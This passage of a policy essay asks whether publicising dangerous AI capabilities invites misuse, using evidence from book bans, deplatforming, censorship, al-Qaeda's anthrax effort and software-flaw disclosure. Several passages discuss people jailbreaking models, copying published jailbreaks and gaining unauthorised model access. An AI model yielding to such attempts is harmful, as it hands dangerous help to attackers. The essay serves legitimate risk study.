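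The data covered 468 banned books. For the 443 outside these 25, the estimated effect was about 1%, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Local authorities had banned most of the 443 only in large batches, which gave each title little publicity. Among the 25, lending rose by about 25% both for books by less experienced authors and for books that got a lot of attention on Twitter, two groups that overlapped, and hardly changed for the rest. A ban can do little to raise awareness of authors who are already widely known.

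The choice of titles may be biased. The researchers picked the books that were banned most often over the whole period, including the months after each book's first ban. A book that was becoming more popular for other reasons could have provoked more bans and so been more likely to be picked. The similar trends before the first ban make this less worrying but don't rule it out.

Young readers contributed to the rise, according to borrowing records from Seattle. Library Journal's *Book Bans in American Libraries* reports that the increase among children came from those who had not previously borrowed books about race or gender identity, so the publicity attracted new readers to these subjects.

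*Book bans in political context* (Goncalves, Langrock and colleagues, 2024), a second study, found a much smaller effect from bans in the 2021–22 school year. The researchers said in the Annenberg School for Communication's *Most U.S. Book Bans Target Children's Literature Featuring Diverse Characters* that the bans had little impact on interest in the books at state or national level, as measured by Google searches and sales. Katie Spoon, one of the researchers, told the University of Colorado Boulder that she doubted many people knew about the bans, because few were reading the books to begin with. The two studies are compatible if a few bans become famous and attract readers while most go unnoticed.

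Danger labels probably vary in the same way. A developer may label a dozen capabilities as dangerous in a system card, and newspapers may report on only one. Attempts to elicit that capability could rise noticeably while the other eleven labels had no effect, and an average across all twelve would hide the rise.

### Attention that rises and then falls

A ban can draw a short burst of attention before a long decline. In *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them*, Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2024) studied 165 bans of 101 influencers by large platforms. They tracked Google searches for each person and visits to their Wikipedia page, and compared these with the figures for influencers who were banned later. Attention jumped in the month of the ban. A year later, it was 63% lower on Google and 43% lower on Wikipedia than the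 comparison suggests it would have been without the ban.

Attention was already rising in the month before the ban, probably because of whatever the influencer had done to get banned, so the ban did not cause all of the jump. When an AI developer announces a label and a new model together, it is similarly hard to tell how much of the attention is due to the label.

The study also bears on the theory that people want a restricted thing more when the restriction might not last. Temporary bans reduced attention, and their effect did not differ significantly from that of permanent bans. But the estimate for Google searches was too imprecise to rule out a large difference in either direction, and people may search for somebody without wanting what they offer.

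On September 3, 2022, the internet company Cloudflare stopped protecting Kiwi Farms, a forum known for harassment, from attacks meant to knock it offline. *No Easy Way Out* (2023) reports that searches for the forum rose sevenfold and visits to its main web addresses doubled the next day, but the surge lasted only a few days. *How can we combat online misinformation?* (2022), a review of ways to limit false information, cites a case in which Facebook mentions of an influencer rose 84% in the week after their account was removed. The figure doesn't show whether the attention lasted beyond that week.

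Less visible restrictions may avoid the burst. Buntain et al. (2020), in *YouTube Recommendations and Effects on Sharing Across Online Social Platforms*, studied what happened when YouTube stopped recommending certain harmful videos without deleting them. People shared less of this content on other platforms too, and shared more mainstream news. The researchers think deleting popular videos would have been more likely to backfire, but they did not test this.

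These results are encouraging for developers, but a restricted AI model may hold public attention for longer than an influencer who loses their accounts. The influencer finds it harder to publish anything new, so people gradually have less reason to look for them. The model may stay in the news for months as its developer grants access to more organisations, releases new versions and publishes new test results.

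A determined minority can also behave differently from the average. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues cite research showing that people who moved to the fringe platform Gab after Twitter banned them became more active and more toxic there, though their audience was smaller. If danger labels had a similar effect, most people would lose interest after the headlines faded, but a few would keep trying, and try harder, perhaps on less protected models. Those few would not show up in Google search data, yet they may account for a large share of the attempts.

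### Free access that few people used

People may not want restricted material even when they know about it and can get it for free. Chen and Yang (2018) tested this in *The Impact of Media Censorship* by giving a randomly chosen group of university students in Beijing a free 18-month subscription to a tool that bypasses Chinese censorship. The tool normally cost $25 a month and took less than a minute to set up.

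Of the students who received only the subscription, 53% activated it. The others probably hadn't overlooked the offer, because 86% of students who won a free video-streaming account, announced in the same way, activated it within a week. Students who regularly used the tool spent more than an hour a day on foreign websites, about half of it on Google, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter. Fewer than 5% of them regularly read foreign news sites.

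Chen and Yang also encouraged some of the students to read foreign news. For two months they sent newsletters about blocked news sites and how their reporting differed from the domestic press, but the students hardly responded. Then they offered $2.50 for each correct answer to quizzes based on the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*. Students began to visit the site and continued after the payments stopped. Over the next 14 months, encouraged students who had activated the tool spent about four minutes a week more on the *New York Times* than students who had received no encouragement. At the end, about 23% of the encouraged students paid to renew their access. In the American Economic Association's *Breaching the Great Firewall* (2019), Yang says that researchers had treated censorship as "just a story about the supply of information" and also needed to think about demand.

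Telling students that the sites existed made little difference, but getting them to use one did. Announcing that an AI model can do something dangerous may therefore leave most people indifferent, while someone who has once got a useful answer may come back for more. However, when China blocked *The Economist* in April 2016, the students who noticed spent significantly more time reading it. They were not chosen at random and may already have been more interested in the magazine, but the result suggests that a new block can attract attention even where years of censorship have left most people uninterested.

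The experiment provides the least evidence about the people most relevant here. Chen and Yang set aside 331 of their 1,807 participants before handing out subscriptions because those students already used a tool to get round censorship. This was sensible for measuring the effect of free access, but it removed the students who had shown the most interest. Someone who already tries regularly to jailbreak models is more like those 331 than like the students in the experiment.

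### From a photograph to a capability

Anyone who found Streisand's photo could save and repost it, after which it didn't matter whether the original stayed online. A capability is harder to spread because each person has to get access to the model, get past its safeguards, work out whether the answer is any good, and put it to use. Meanwhile, the developer can close accounts and fix the weakness in the safeguards. But if a developer releases a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, people can copy the whole model as easily as a photo. Even without the weights, they can copy what a model produces, such as working attack code, so one success may serve many people.

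The Streisand case is therefore a better guide to attempts than to successes. Typing a request into a chat window takes hardly more effort than clicking on a photo, so a headline about a released model could easily prompt thousands of people to send one request each out of curiosity. Most would get a refusal and stop there. If the developer has withheld the model, curious people can't send it a request at all. They may try a less restricted model or wait for a release, and a few may seek unauthorised access, as did the people who gained it to Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

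How easy a restriction is to bypass affects how long people keep trying more than whether they try at all. Chinese internet users could install a VPN in minutes and had little to fear from the authorities. A jailbreak may take hours of trial and error and get the user's account banned. Publicity should therefore lead many people to try once or twice but far fewer to persist, unless somebody publishes a method others can copy.

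More people hear of a restriction when it is more visible, and the evidence on this point from book bans applies well to AI labels. The book bans that increased reading were the ones people talked about. The effect of a label also depends on whether people had already heard of the capability. A developer's fame doesn't make its labels harmless, as an author's fame seems to have done for a book ban, because people can know a model well without ever having thought of using it to attack a computer network.

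How suddenly a restriction arrives matters mainly when a developer tightens the safeguards on a model that people already use, because restrictions on a new model don't disrupt anyone's habits. The announcement of a new model can still be sudden, though.

Opposition to a restriction depends on which capability the developer restricts. Jansen and Martin's famous cases usually have a sympathetic victim, such as a nine-year-old Scottish girl whose council stopped her from photographing her school lunches for her blog. A developer that restricts its own model does not silence anyone, and hardly anyone will publicly defend a right to get help with biological weapons. Restrictions on cybersecurity are more contentious, because defenders need many of the same skills as attackers. A security researcher who can't get a model's help with legitimate work is a much more sympathetic victim, and has the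 skill to look for a way around the refusal.

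## How a warning tells would-be attackers what is possible

Reactance and curiosity can lead people who meant no harm to try to elicit a capability labelled as dangerous. People who already want to do harm may instead learn from a credible warning that a method is worth considering, in the judgment of people who have studied the danger closely. Very few readers use warnings this way compared with the number who might test a chatbot after seeing a headline, but they are the main reason developers restrict these capabilities.

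### Data, ideas and attention

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or help somebody cause it. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the blueprint for a nuclear weapon, while an idea hazard comes from a general idea without the details. A physicist who hears that fission could power a bomb may be able to work out the rest, and news that somebody has built one helps further because it proves that it can be done. An attention hazard comes from pointing people towards something dangerous that is already public.

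Drawing attention to one method matters because there are so many ways to do harm. Bostrom writes that an adversary "faces a vast search task" in finding the most effective one. Suppose a group has thought of twenty methods and can investigate only two. If it picked at random, each method would have a one in ten chance of being chosen. If its enemy's officials keep talking about one of the twenty, the group will probably investigate that one, even though it has learned nothing about how the method works. Accurate warnings are the most useful to such a group because they reveal the defenders' real weaknesses.

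A published jailbreak is a data hazard. A danger label is an idea hazard if it reveals that a model can do something few people thought possible, and an attention hazard if it repeats what specialists already knew. Once the news is out, repeating it adds little to an idea hazard, but each new headline can renew an attention hazard. An idea alone can be enough for skilled people. In 2008, the discoverer of a flaw in DNS, the internet's address system, announced it without the details, and outsiders worked them out.

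Bostrom lists possible harms and deliberately doesn't estimate how common or serious they are. To find out whether warnings guide attackers, someone would have to observe a group from the inside as it chose its weapons, which has happened at least once, by accident.

### A message on a second-hand computer

In late 2001, the *Wall Street Journal* reporter Alan Cullison was covering the war in Afghanistan. According to ArtsJournal (2004), he bought two computers that somebody had stolen from al-Qaeda's central office in Kabul the night before the city fell. Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, had been the main user of one of them. Some of the contents were ordinary office business. History News Network's *Al Qaeda at the Office* (2004) quotes a message in which Zawahiri asks a subordinate to explain a $756 mobile phone bill, a detail that a forger would be unlikely to invent.

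On April 15, 1999, Zawahiri wrote to Muhammad Atif, al-Qaeda's military chief, about a book he was reading. Pita and Gunaratna reproduce part of the message in *Revisiting Al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*. Zawahiri wrote that although "these weapons" were extremely dangerous, al-Qaeda "only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention to them". The enemy, he explained, had kept worrying aloud that such weapons were simple to make from materials anyone could get. He considered them as destructive as nuclear weapons, and thought the fastest, safest and cheapest way to start was to find a specialist.

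Pita and Gunaratna suggest that Zawahiri may have been thinking of William Cohen, the US Secretary of Defense. In November 1997 Cohen held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the population. A photograph of Cohen with the bag was allegedly also found in Afghanistan. A bag of sugar is easier to remember than a written threat assessment, and Bostrom has a separate category, the evocation hazard, for cases where a vivid presentation has an effect that dry prose would not.

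Zawahiri's enemies were right that anthrax is dangerous but wrong that it is simple to turn into a weapon. Bostrom's definition covers only true information, so this case only partly fits it. The false claim may even have mattered more than the true one, since a group with little money has no reason to pursue a weapon it believes only a state could make.

### What became of the programme

Zawahiri and Atif started work in May 1999. They called the project "Yogurt" and gave it a budget of $2,000 to $4,000, which the Combating Terrorism Center, a research centre at the US military academy, calls "meager". Their first recruit was Abdur Rauf Ahmed, a Pakistani microbiologist who travelled to Europe to look for a disease-causing strain and vaccines. By his own account he got neither, and he complained about the lack of money. Zawahiri dropped him in 2000. Yazid Sufaat, a former Malaysian army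 captain with a bachelor's degree, replaced him and worked at a laboratory in Kandahar until the US-led invasion forced al-Qaeda to abandon it. Malaysian police arrested Sufaat in December 2001.

Specialists disagree about how far the programme got. Leitenberg (2009), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of Bioterrorism*, calls the work "incompetent in the extreme" and writes that al-Qaeda never obtained a disease-causing strain. Harmouch (2025), in *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism*, writes that it did obtain anthrax strains and that only the invasion stopped it. A paper from Harvard's Belfer Center describes a "sophisticated" project that Zawahiri ran personally. An American commission concluded in 2005 that the programme had been further ahead than intelligence agencies first thought, but even a very basic programme would fit that description if the agencies had known almost nothing about it. Al-Qaeda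 did not finish a usable weapon in any of these accounts.

The programme failed, but it still counts as an attempt. Zawahiri's message is unusually direct evidence because he himself linked the programme to his enemies' warnings.

### Did the warnings cause it?

Leitenberg writes that al-Qaeda's efforts "were specifically provoked by the severely overheated discussion in the United States". One sentence in one message from Zawahiri is thin evidence for that claim. Zawahiri was also trying to interest a colleague in a project, and mentioning the enemy's fear would have helped persuade him whether or not it had prompted Zawahiri's own interest.

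Al-Qaeda also seems to have been interested in such weapons well before 1999. Bin Laden declared in 1998 that acquiring weapons of mass destruction was a religious duty, and Pita and Gunaratna trace a committee for such weapons back to the structure al-Qaeda formalised in the early 1990s. Salama and Hansell, in *Does Intent Equal Capability?*, mention allegations that bin Laden's associates tried to buy anthrax and plague bacteria in Kazakhstan in the mid-1990s, but warn that most such reports are uncorroborated. Leitenberg himself dates al-Qaeda's anthrax effort from 1997, two years before the message. If even some of this is right, Zawahiri cannot have meant literally that nobody in al-Qaeda had thought about these weapons until Americans worried about them.

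It isn't even certain which weapons Zawahiri meant. Leitenberg adds "BW", for biological weapons, when he quotes the sentence. Peter Bergen, an American writer on terrorism, adds "chemical and biological" in the version collected by the website 911plus. Bergen's reading fits better, because Zawahiri asked for a book on chemical warfare in the same message and the project covered both kinds. It also makes the sentence harder to take at face value, because the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, and the attack was reported worldwide.

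George Tenet, who led the CIA at the time, later wrote that Aum's attack got al-Qaeda interested in weapons of mass destruction. His explanation and Zawahiri's may both be partly right, because the attack also alarmed American officials. In that case the attack both prompted the warnings and showed terrorists what was possible, and no one can say how much the warnings added to al-Qaeda's interest.

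The budget suggests that the warnings did not make a strong impression. According to Harmouch, al-Qaeda had paid $1.5 million for uranium in Sudan in the 1990s, hundreds of times what it set aside for Yogurt. If its leaders had believed Cohen's claim that an amount the size of a bag of sugar could kill half of Washington, they would surely have budgeted more than $4,000 for the weapon.

The years after the 2001 anthrax attacks also provided a rough test on a larger scale. Letters containing anthrax were sent to American politicians and journalists, and five people died. Official warnings then became much louder, and the US government authorised $57 billion for defence against biological weapons over the following years. If warnings were a strong cause of attempts, other groups should have started biological weapons programmes, but in 2009 Leitenberg knew of no public sign that any other international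 terrorist group had done so. Governments were also pursuing terrorists much harder in those years, which may have hidden an effect. Still, this record fits badly with Leitenberg's prediction that warnings would bring a successful attack sooner.

The message does support the narrower claim that al-Qaeda already wanted to kill large numbers of people and that its enemies' fear probably helped make one kind of weapon a higher priority. Without the warnings, Zawahiri might have reached the same idea later, through Aum's example or the kind of book he was reading.

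### The gap between wanting a weapon and having one

Most groups that have wanted such weapons have failed to make effective ones, according to Bergen's review in CTC Sentinel (2026). Aum had hundreds of millions of dollars and recruited scientists, but its sarin killed 13 people in a crowded subway. The Islamic State once controlled more people than live in New York City and could tax them at will, yet it made only crude chemical weapons. By comparison, one man with a semi-automatic weapon and no training from a terrorist group killed 49 people at an Orlando nightclub in 2016. That was about ten times as many as died from the anthrax letters, which the FBI attributed to a leading American biological weapons researcher.

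A warning that drew attackers towards a method beyond their abilities could waste their time and money, and might save lives. But nobody could rely on this if the method was about to become easier.

Harmouch disagrees that lack of ability held al-Qaeda back. She credits the intelligence services that broke up its laboratories and killed or captured its specialists, and argues that this pressure has since weakened while the group's intent has not. From her evidence, al-Qaeda also no longer seems to need its enemies to give it the idea of using biological weapons. Its leaders have published books urging followers to acquire weapons of mass destruction, and it has used the economic damage from COVID-19 in its propaganda as an example of what a single biological threat could do.

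A group like that would learn little about biological weapons from an AI danger label, but it may learn something new about expertise. Zawahiri wanted a specialist. A label based on Anthropic's lower threshold, which concerns helping people with basic technical training, would mean that some of the expertise such a group lacks may be available for the price of a subscription. Expertise alone was not enough for Rauf, who had the training but couldn't get the materials or the money he needed.

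Bergen thinks AI and synthetic biology may now lower the barriers. He says this feels like a real danger rather than political hype because the people raising the alarm lead the AI industry. Would-be attackers could reason the same way. They might dismiss a politician's warning as exaggeration but believe a company that calls its own product dangerous, because the company has tested it and has a commercial reason to say it is safe. More cynical attackers could take the label for advertising, since it makes the model sound powerful.

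Other research Bergen cites suggests that terrorists pay more attention to what has worked for others. Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian wrote in July 2026 that terrorists are often "capable adopters" of technology rather than pioneers. Two months earlier, Andrew Glazzard, David McIlhatton and Paul Martin pointed out that terrorists usually prefer accessible, reliable technology. A developer's statement that a model might be able to help with a weapon should therefore interest most groups less than news that somebody has used a model successfully.

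Terrorists can also learn from one another. Antonia Juelich of Cambridge University interviewed 27 former members of the Nigerian group Boko Haram for a study published in July 2026. She found that the group had used AI to plan attacks and design explosives, and that members of the Islamic State had trained its militants in person. None of this involved weapons of mass destruction. Her findings suggest that a group with experienced allies can find out what AI is good for without reading a developer's announcement.

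### What silence gives away

Experts can learn from a developer's silence, even when the developer stays silent to avoid guiding attackers. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov inferred that the United States was working on an atomic bomb because American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission.

In 1940 Flyorov and a colleague discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split without an outside trigger. In 1942, while serving in the armed forces, he came across some recent foreign scientific journals. *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, a short profile from Scientific Russia, recounts that he noticed they no longer carried articles on nuclear physics. He concluded that Western scientists were working on a bomb and that their research had become secret. He wrote to Stalin urging him to restart Soviet research and build a bomb too.

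Flyorov was right, but his letter may not have changed much. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*, it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw it. Högselius and Klüppelberg write in *Bomb Geographies* that Soviet intelligence had learned of the British and American efforts soon after Germany invaded in June 1941, and that these reports made the Kremlin more interested in its nuclear scientists. So although the case is good evidence that silence can reveal a secret, it is much weaker evidence that the silence caused the Soviet bomb project.

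Silence can also have innocent causes. A blog post by the bookseller JF Ptak Science Books notes that the lack of any American response to a Soviet discovery helped convince the Soviets that the United States was developing a bomb. The post also offers another reason for the silence, the Soviet Union's non-aggression pact with Nazi Germany.

How much a reader should infer depends on how unusual the silence is. Suppose a physicist starts out thinking that there is a 10% chance of a secret bomb project. If there is one, the chance that the articles stop is 90%. If there isn't, they might still stop because of the war, with a chance of 20%. Once they stop, the physicist should put the chance of a secret project at about 33%:

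(0.10 × 0.90) ÷ (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.20) ≈ 0.33

If the journals had rarely published on the subject, making the chance of silence without a project 80%, the same calculation would give only 11%. Flyorov could draw a conclusion because physicists had published openly and then stopped.

An AI developer that has never published its biological test results reveals little by staying silent. But if it has published them for every earlier model and omits them for its newest, readers will suspect the results were alarming. Withholding or restricting a model invites the same suspicion. Bostrom adds that an adversary who discovers someone is hiding an idea may conclude it is valuable and put more effort into exploring it.

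However, silence alerts different people than a warning does, because only readers who know what was published before can notice that something is missing. Rival developers, intelligence services and researchers who read every system card would notice, and many of them could build a similar model or get access to one without a jailbreak. Zawahiri learned about his weapons from public alarm and a book, and he probably wouldn't have noticed a few articles missing from a physics journal.

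## What disclosure does to attacks in software security

Zawahiri's message records how warnings affected one reader. Measuring how often warnings lead to attacks requires many warnings and a way to count attacks, and software security has both. People announce thousands of software flaws every year, and monitoring systems record how often attackers try to use them. These records are the nearest thing to a count of attempts before and after a public warning.

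### When to tell the public

A researcher who discovers a flaw has to decide whom to tell, and when. Supporters of full disclosure would publish the details immediately, even if the vendor (the company that makes the program) has no patch that fixes the flaw. Their best argument is that attackers can use flaws that nobody has announced. *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2013) identified 18 flaws that attackers had used for an average of 312 days before anybody announced them. Publication lets users take precautions and gives the vendor a strong reason to hurry.

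Supporters of secrecy answer that only a few attackers may know about a flaw before it is published, but anyone can learn of it afterwards, and most users are defenceless until there is a patch. Some question whether people should look for flaws at all. *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure* (Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, 2006) cites Eric Rescorla's 2004 argument that finding flaws hardly improves software quality. If a program has a great many flaws, fixing one leaves attackers plenty of others.

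Coordinated disclosure is a compromise in which the researcher reports the flaw privately to the vendor and publishes it after a fix or a deadline. This is meant to let users get the patch by the time attackers learn of the flaw, and to stop the vendor from delaying indefinitely. Project Zero, a Google team that searches widely used software for flaws, gives vendors 90 days. Google Project Zero (2019) reported that one vendor had become 40% faster at responding over seven years, and that Google had extended the deadline in only 10 of 2,103 cases. According to PortSwigger (2022), vendors fixed the flaws that the team reported in 2021 in 52 days on average, down from 80 days in 2019. Nobody can say how much of the improvement is due to the policy, because there is no comparison group of vendors that faced no deadline.

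Bilge and Dumitras write that most people in the dispute over disclosure agree that publishing a vulnerability leads to more attacks. The disagreement is about whether faster patches justify the additional attacks, which depends partly on how many there are.

### Counting attacks on decoy computers

Arora and colleagues measured attacks with 14 decoy computers. The decoys had no real users, so any traffic that matched a known method of attack was almost certainly an attack. The decoys recorded all the traffic they received, so the researchers could recognise attacks on flaws that were still secret when the attacks happened. The researchers picked 328 flaws at random from a public database and counted attacks on them during nine periods of five to seven days between November 2002 and December 2003. Attackers used only 44 of the flaws.

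The table shows how publishing or patching a flaw changed the number of daily attacks per decoy, according to two of the paper's calculations and a corrected version of the first.

| Calculation | Publishing a secret flaw | Patching a published flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Changes between periods, as printed | +0.74 | −0.48 |
| The same, with an apparent error corrected | +0.25 | about 0 |
| Regression comparing each flaw with itself | +0.11 | +0.17 |

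The first calculation seems to contain a sign error. Between two of the periods, attacks on published flaws fell from 2.24 to 0.28 a day, but the paper treats this as a rise of 1.96. With the correction, the effect of publication is too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of this size, and the benefit of patching disappears. The regression, which also allows for overall changes in the number of attacks, shows a small increase after publication and, more surprisingly, another after the patch.

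A third calculation, which accounts for the time since publication and since the patch, suggests why patching can seem to have opposite effects. A patch reduces attacks on a flaw that is already public. If the flaw was secret, the patch also reveals it, and attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program to see what changed. Attacks then jump and gradually decline. The first attack came an average of 16 days after publication when a patch was released with the announcement, compared with 40 days when there was no patch. The model predicts tens of attacks per decoy per day, but the actual average was below one for secret, published and patched flaws alike, so the direction of its estimated effects is more believable than their size.

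Decoys also miss attackers who have chosen a particular company as a target. They attract people and programs that attack whatever they find on the internet.

### Faster attacks, but slightly fewer

*The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume* (Ransbotham and Mitra, 2013) analysed security alerts for 960 organisations that were clients of an American security company. When researchers disclosed a flaw immediately, attacks spread sooner and reached a slightly larger share of the clients, but the total number of attacks was slightly lower.

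Immediate disclosure tells more attackers about a flaw from the beginning, but it also tells more defenders, and attackers may give up earlier because fewer targets are still vulnerable. Suppose that after a delayed disclosure attackers make 100 attempts a week for 20 weeks, or 2,000 in total. After an immediate disclosure they might start a month earlier and make 150 attempts a week, but stop after 12 weeks, for a total of 1,800. A researcher who looked only at the first few weeks would conclude that immediate disclosure had greatly increased the number of attacks.

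The study is about the timing of disclosure, so it doesn't show that publishing a flaw leads to fewer attacks than keeping it secret permanently.

### A rise of up to 100,000-fold

Bilge and Dumitras found a far larger effect. They searched records from 11 million Windows computers for malicious files that used known flaws. For 18 flaws, such files had appeared before the flaw became public, which showed that attackers had used it in secret. After disclosure, the volume of attacks on these flaws rose by up to 100,000-fold.

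This figure is the top of the range, and it comes from a graph of the number of malicious software variants. Bilge and Dumitras recorded between 183 and 85,000 more variants each day after disclosure than before. Criminals often repackage the same program to get past antivirus software, so the number of variants can grow without any increase in the number of attackers. Bilge and Dumitras doubt that repackaging alone could explain such a large rise. They think many criminals copied attacks that had already worked.

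Attacks were also very rare before disclosure. Fifteen of the 18 flaws had affected fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers, because attackers who have a secret flaw tend to save it for valuable targets.

### Why the results differ so much

Arora and colleagues base their study on a simple model of attackers, which amounts to this:

attacks = attackers × share who know the flaw × share who find it worth using × attacks each

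It has almost the same form as the calculation of elicitation attempts, which uses awareness of the capability, the share of people who try to elicit it, and the number of times each person tries. Publication increases the share of attackers who know about the flaw. It can also make attacks easier, because people share tools. But as users protect themselves, fewer attacks succeed, so fewer attackers find the flaw worth using.

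The three studies looked at different flaws and at different points in this process. Bilge and Dumitras chose flaws for which a few attackers already had working tools. If five attackers each use such a flaw twice a month, there are 10 attacks a month. If 50,000 people then get the tool and each run it 20 times a month, there are a million, a 100,000-fold increase. Arora and colleagues chose flaws at random, and attackers ignored most of these both before and after publication. Even a big jump for a handful of flaws is a fraction of an attack per day when averaged over all 328. Ransbotham and Mitra studied the effect of early publication on the total number of attacks, which users' precautions have had time to reduce.

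For most flaws, then, a public announcement changes little. Attacks increase greatly when one already works and others can copy it. Announcing an AI capability might have a similar effect if a few people had already learned to elicit it and the announcement helped others find their method.

### When the attack code is public

Some researchers publish exploit code, a program or demonstration that shows how to attack a flaw. Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction* examined almost 60,000 flaws published from 2017 to 2020. The security company Kenna commissioned the work and supplied data from nearly 500 organisations. Attackers used only 3.7% of the flaws. About a third of these had public exploit code. They accounted for nearly 15 times as much attack activity as the rest, and the attacks reached six times as many organisations.

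Cyentia's figures imply that attackers used about 20% of the flaws with public exploit code and 2.6% of those without it. People who write exploit code have good reason to prefer flaws that are easy to use or that affect popular programs, and attackers like the same flaws for the same reasons. Researchers may also sometimes publish code because attackers are already using the flaw. Either explanation would predict a gap like this, so the figures don't show how much of it the code caused.

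In one comparison of more similar flaws, Cyentia looked only at those that let an attacker run programs remotely on someone else's computer. The ratio rose from 15 to nearly 30, so the gap isn't due to exploit writers favouring this powerful type of flaw. But the comparison didn't account for how many people use each program, which could matter just as much.

The institute also found that when exploit code came out before the patch, attacks came an average of 98 days earlier relative to the patch. It tested whether early code helps defenders by getting them to fix their systems sooner, and found that they took about 10 days longer when code came out early. It also tested whether early code only helps security companies detect attacks that were happening anyway. Detection rules came out later for these flaws, however, and organisations recorded less than 0.2% of attacks on the first day that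 a rule was available.

Cyentia's claim that it "ruled out all other hypotheses" is too strong, because it didn't test whether exploit writers and attackers favour the same flaws. Measuring from the date of the patch also makes attacks look early when a vendor is slow to release one, even if the attacks began at the usual time.

Publishing exploit code must account for some of the fifteenfold difference, since it lets people attack who couldn't have written the code themselves, and criminals build it into their tools. Tracking each flaw over time to see whether attacks jump when its code appears would give a better estimate. Without that, the fifteenfold figure probably overstates the effect of publishing code. In AI, the equivalent of exploit code is a published jailbreak, not a danger label.

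### Attacks that come before the announcement

Attackers sometimes act before a flaw is made public. GreyNoise, a company that monitors malicious internet traffic, studied 216 surges of activity against products such as firewalls and remote-access tools. In 80% of cases, a new flaw in the same technology was disclosed within the next six weeks, and in 50% within three. A newer GreyNoise study, reported by the news site Cybersecurity Dive, covered 18 vendors between December 2025 and March 2026. About half of the surges were followed by a disclosure from the targeted vendor within three weeks, and nearly two-thirds within six.

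These percentages mean little unless we know how often vendors disclose flaws anyway. If a vendor announced a new flaw once every four weeks on average, at random times, the chance of at least one announcement would be 53% in any three-week period and 78% in any six-week period. Surges unrelated to the flaws would then be followed by disclosures about as often as the surges GreyNoise found. GreyNoise also sells this kind of data as an early warning, so it has a commercial interest in the pattern.

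Individual cases are more convincing because the attackers used the same flaw that the vendor later announced. According to Cybersecurity Dive, GreyNoise saw attackers exploiting a severe Cisco flaw 39 days before Cisco disclosed it, and a VMware flaw 36 days before its disclosure. Arora and colleagues also estimated that attacks on secret flaws slowly increase as publication approaches.

A wave of attacks can also prompt an announcement, because vendors often learn of a flaw from attacks that exploit it. Somebody who counted attacks only after the announcement would then wrongly attribute the rise to the announcement, when it had already begun. The same could happen with AI if a developer noticed more attempts to misuse a model and warned the public. The attempts would then have caused the label, which adds to the problem of confounding.

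### A flaw announced without its details

Announcements of software flaws often include technical details that danger labels leave out. A closer comparison is the flaw that the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found in early 2008 in DNS, the internet's address system. The flaw let attackers send people to fake websites or intercept their email.

Kaminsky told the main vendors about the flaw in secret. CERT, an American centre that coordinates the handling of software flaws, contacted roughly 150 vendors, according to a presentation on its response (Faber, 2008). The vendors released their patches together on July 8. Kaminsky held a press conference the same day and asked other researchers not to speculate publicly about the details for 30 days. He planned to reveal them at a conference on August 6.

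The details of Kaminsky's DNS flaw stayed secret for 13 days. MIT Technology Review's *The Flaw at the Heart of the Internet* (2008) describes how Halvar Flake, a German security researcher, read some basic material, including the German Wikipedia article on DNS, and posted a guess that he expected to be wrong. The guess was close but incomplete, according to *Kaminsky's DNS Issue Leaked* (natron, 2008), a post on a security mailing list. Matasano, a security company that Kaminsky had briefed, then published a full explanation and soon took it down, but copies had already spread. CircleID's *Day 30* dates the leak to July 21, the first public attack code to July 23 and reports of possible attacks to July 28.

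At least one other person had worked out the flaw much sooner. Kaminsky wrote in his slides for a later talk, *Black Ops 2008* (2008), that the first finder needed about two days. These researchers had the patches to work from, and he acknowledged in Route Fifty's *DNS may be patched, but danger still lurks* (2008): "All patches can be reverse engineered". The vendors had deliberately chosen a patch that hid the exact nature of the flaw, but it still showed which part of the system to examine. The case therefore can't show how quickly experts would have found the flaw from the announcement alone.

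Edge (2008) wrote in *Details of the DNS flaw revealed* that people largely ignored the request for silence, whereas Kaminsky thought that researchers had mostly stayed quiet. Both could be right about different people, and somebody who worked out the flaw in two days evidently did not publish it. Flake broke the silence on principle. He thought it gave people only "a warm and fuzzy feeling" and no extra time, according to iTnews' *DNS flaw details heighten urgency to patch*.

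Withholding the details also made the warning less believable. Some experts suspected that Kaminsky was promoting his conference talk, and system administrators complained that they couldn't weigh the danger against the trouble of installing the patch. Two prominent sceptics changed their minds only after Kaminsky spoke to them privately. One of them, Thomas Ptacek, worked for Matasano, which later leaked the flaw. A developer that warns of a dangerous AI capability has a similar problem, because evidence detailed enough to convince sceptics may also help people elicit the capability.

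The publicity helped defenders too. By the day of Kaminsky's talk, patches protected more than 120 million broadband customers, and 70% of Fortune 500 companies had patched their mail servers. Between 30% and 40% of the internet's name servers, the computers that look up addresses, were still vulnerable. *One in ten DNS servers still vulnerable to poisoning* put the figure at just over 10%, or about 1.3 million servers, after four months.

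Nobody knows how many attacks there would have been if the vendors had released the patch without a press conference. Experts might have taken longer to study it, but administrators would have had less reason to install it. The security writer Bruce Schneier defended the announcement in *The DNS Vulnerability*, arguing that there was no reason to believe Kaminsky was the first to find the flaw and that he certainly wouldn't have been the last.

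### Announcing that a report exists

Project Zero has been testing an even briefer warning since July 2025. About a week after it reports a flaw to a vendor, it publishes the names of the vendor and product, the report date and the 90-day deadline, but withholds the technical details until the deadline (Willis, 2025).

The notices are mainly for companies that build the vendor's software into their own products. A phone maker, for example, may take months to pass on a fix that a chip maker has already written. Willis expected the notices to draw public attention to unfixed flaws. He called them "an alert, not a blueprint" and denied that they would help attackers.

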